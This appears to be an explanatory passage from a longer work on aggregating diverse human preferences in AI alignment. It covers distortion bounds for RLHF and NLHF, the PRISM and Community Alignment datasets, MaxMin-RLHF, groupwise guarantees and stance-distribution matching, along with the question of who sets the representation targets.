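One might defend a system that outvotes minorities if it made people better off on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far short of that standard it can fall. They assume that each person gets some utility, u, between 0 and 1, from each answer, and picks a over b with probability

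σ(c [u(a) − u(b)]),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The constant c measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained one, in the worst case.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

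even with unlimited raters. This is 1.08 when c is 1 and about 2.5 when c is 5. The limit rises with c because reliable raters reveal less about the strength of their preferences: someone who always picks the better answer does so whether it is slightly better or far better.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Take c = 5, and suppose that one answer is worth 1 to about 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the minority. When the minority's answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it, while the majority picks the other answer only 62% of the time. The minority's answer therefore wins half its comparisons overall. It can't be distinguished from the others using the comparison records, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

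RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, its distortion can approach c when c is large, and with the penalty it can grow exponentially with c. In Gölz and colleagues' example of exponential growth, the base model almost never gives the answer that most people love. That leaves two other answers, and training results in the one that only a tiny minority likes.

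An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the example about leaving home, NLHF would always answer "move out", which beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45. From the same preferences, RLHF without a penalty would settle on "talk it over". NLHF has the better guarantee for average welfare, but in this example it would always give 45% of raters the answer they rank last.

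Gölz and colleagues describe worst cases and didn't measure how often real populations resemble them. Average utility is also meaningful only if the strength of one person's feelings can be compared with another's. But the theory gives developers a reason to record which ratings came from the same person. With several comparisons from each rater, a training method might detect a group that consistently makes the same unusual choices, which isn't possible when every rating comes from a different person.

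### What raters disagree about

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains such records. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a choice between two answers, these ratings show how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, though people may use the scale differently.

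In a survey taken before they chose between models, participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26, compared with standard deviations of 14 to 16 for the other qualities. So people differ over how much cultural alignment they want as well as over which culture's values a model should have. Participants' survey answers only weakly matched their later reasons for choosing a model, so developers can't simply replace ratings with a questionnaire.

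All PRISM participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. To study disagreement within and between countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot in their own language and picked the best of four responses. For most requests, two responses took opposite sides on either secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus economic and physical security, two contrasts that account for much of the variation in the WVS. The third response was balanced, and the fourth came from Llama 3.3 70B.

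In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. Raters within a country therefore differ, so adding Indian raters to an American sample adds a range of preferences rather than a single "Indian" one.

### Candidates that never reach the ballot

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the model that generates the answers produces only secular ones, believers can pick the kindest of them but can't show that they wanted a religious one.

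This seems to be common. The researchers had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. When a model independently generated four answers to a request, on average only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that emphasised security. If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every request, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of individual answers. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

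The result limits what more representative raters can achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that prompting, SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method all struggled to learn traditional or security-oriented preferences from ordinary sets of candidate responses. Even the candidates in PRISM, which came from 21 models, varied too little. If the candidates don't differ in ways that matter to religious raters, a developer could recruit thousands of those raters and learn almost nothing about their religious preferences.

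As a simple remedy, the researchers prompted one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", so that each response made similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-oriented one to 53%. Models learned the neglected preferences better with all the training methods, and candidates from this one model worked better than independent candidates from 21 models. That such a simple prompt worked also supports the view that models have learned perspectives that rarely appear in their default responses.

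Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same responses.

### Protecting smaller groups

Better candidate answers help a minority express its preference, but the reward model can still favor the majority's. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine preferences. A hypothetical case illustrates what each method does. Two groups make up 90% and 10% of users, and each group gets a utility of 1 from its own preferred answer and 0 from the other's.

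| Method | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, strongly optimised | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Target that matches the groups' sizes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A separate answer for each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chakraborty and colleagues, who argue that RLHF may ignore minorities, proposed *MaxMin-RLHF* in 2024. It chooses the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest reward:

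max over π of min over g of E[r_g(y)],

where r_g is group g's reward. This resembles minimax weighting of text, but protects people's satisfaction with the answers instead of the model's ability to predict their writing. No group can be sacrificed for the average. The larger group pays for that protection, and in the table its utility falls by half.

The method also ignores the groups' sizes, so a sect of a thousand people would count as much as a religion with a billion followers if both were on the list of groups. It can also favour bland answers. If a noncommittal answer were worth 0.6 to both groups, the method would give it to everyone, every time. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, so someone has to decide how to compare rewards across groups before anyone can tell which group is worst off.

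Giving each group its own answer avoids this conflict, provided that the model knows who is asking. Sun and colleagues did this with CuMA, which chooses adapters by user profile, and tested it on both PRISM and Community Alignment. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that keeps a separate mix of answers for each group on a list, such as women, Muslims or people over 60. A user receives a blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison they make updates all of those mixes. With enough data, the method gives every group the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, which limits how far the group's average utility can fall below the best it could get from one fixed mix. If a group's members share a favourite answer, the method can come close to the best possible result for them.

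Brodkey and colleagues tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. They calculated the distortion for the group that fared worst out of six overlapping groups, one of which included everyone.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate mixes for each group | 1.08 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| The same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
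| NLHF | 1.28 |

Learning from pooled preferences raised average welfare but lowered the welfare of several groups, and it left the worst-off group with less than a random choice would have. The size of the effect may not carry over to religion or family, because the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and because disagreements about coffee are mild. But pooling can clearly do harm even when nobody's preferences are extreme.

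Small groups remain at a disadvantage because fewer raters belong to them. The error in the guarantee is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters in the group, so it is about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for everyone together. The method also requires users' groups to be identified during both training and use, which creates the same problems of privacy and stereotyping as choosing adapters by profile. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, knowing it doesn't improve the guarantee.

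When a model doesn't know who is asking, a developer can instead fix how often it expresses each view. Dierking and colleagues' *stance-distribution matching* adds a second penalty to RLHF:

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q).

The developer chooses the target q, which gives the desired share of answers from each perspective, and p is the model's actual share. A smaller η pulls the model more strongly towards the target. In the best solution, the share of perspective s is proportional to

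p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = β / (β + η),

where p_RLHF is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. The answers within each perspective keep the same relative probabilities as under RLHF, so the model can still learn to write a clear and polite answer from either side.

In the example with raters split 55 to 45, ordinary RLHF at an inverse temperature of 20 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. With a target of 55 to 45 and η = 1, that falls to 59%. The figure stays just below 60% however weak the penalty for diverging from the base model becomes, so stronger optimisation can no longer eliminate the minority's answer.

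Dierking and colleagues ran two preliminary tests on a version of Llama 3 8B. In the first, they rewarded competitive answers over caring ones and set a target for answers about hierarchy and equality. The model's probability of choosing the competitive answer rose from 43% early in training to 97%, while its divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, they rewarded indulgent answers and set a target for answers about individualism. The probability of the indulgent answer rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The researchers think progress was slower in the second test because many questions about individualism also involve indulgence.

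These runs show that a developer can train strongly on one value while moving another closer to a target. They don't show that the result represents any real population, since the targets were invented and gave both sides equal weight. The model that judged the answers during training also judged the results. The researchers also matched the target across all relevant questions combined, not on each question. A model could meet a 50-50 target by always supporting hierarchy at work and always supporting equality at home, which would leave a minority's view out of the answers on the question it cares about most.

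### Who sets the target?

Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of target to the developer and treat how to choose it as a separate question from the technical problem. Kirk and colleagues reject a neat division between the technical and moral parts of alignment. The example of hierarchy at work and at home supports them, because matching across questions instead of within each one looks like an implementation detail but can determine whether a minority's views are represented.

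No division of votes is neutral, just as no weighting of training text is. If developers gave the five countries in Community Alignment equal votes, Italy would have 20%. If they weighted votes by population, Italy would have about 3%, and India would outvote the other four combined. Weighting by number of users would favour countries where the product already sells well. If developers don't choose weights, the weights depend on whom they happened to recruit. For example, PRISM's British and American samples are large because the researchers wanted them to be representative of those two countries, so pooling the whole dataset without adjustment gives the two countries around two fifths of the votes.

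A public vote on the target would make the decision more legitimate, but people would still have to agree on who votes and how to count the votes. Some voting rules would also again reward voters for misreporting their views.

Proportional answers raise a further problem when a norm harms people. A model that matched the spread of Kenyan answers to the World Values Survey question on wife-beating would sometimes express some support for it. That may suit a simulated survey, but it would be indefensible as advice. Two women who asked the same question could also get opposite answers by chance.

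A defender of proportional targets can reply that the targets were never meant for such cases. Dierking and colleagues apply theirs only to questions that people can reasonably answer from several perspectives, and a developer can leave a perspective out of the target. A model can also report accurately how many people hold a view without recommending the view at the same rate. Critics will answer that somebody still has to decide what is reasonable, and that a secular developer might exclude a religious minority's views on marriage along with its defence of violence. That risk is a reason to draw the line narrowly and publicly. A rule against endorsing violence, for example, would not affect disagreements about living with one's parents or deferring to a manager.

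Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. A fanatic may care more about controlling other people's behaviour than those people care about any single answer, and anyone can exaggerate how much they care.

The people a norm harms often belong to the community that holds it. A model that gives each community its preferred answer may therefore give the answer their relatives want, as the model trained for Iraq did. Brodkey and colleagues' method could protect a young woman better if the women of her community were a separate group, and adding groups only slightly increases the data the method needs. But each new group must have enough raters to learn from, and somebody has to think of adding it.
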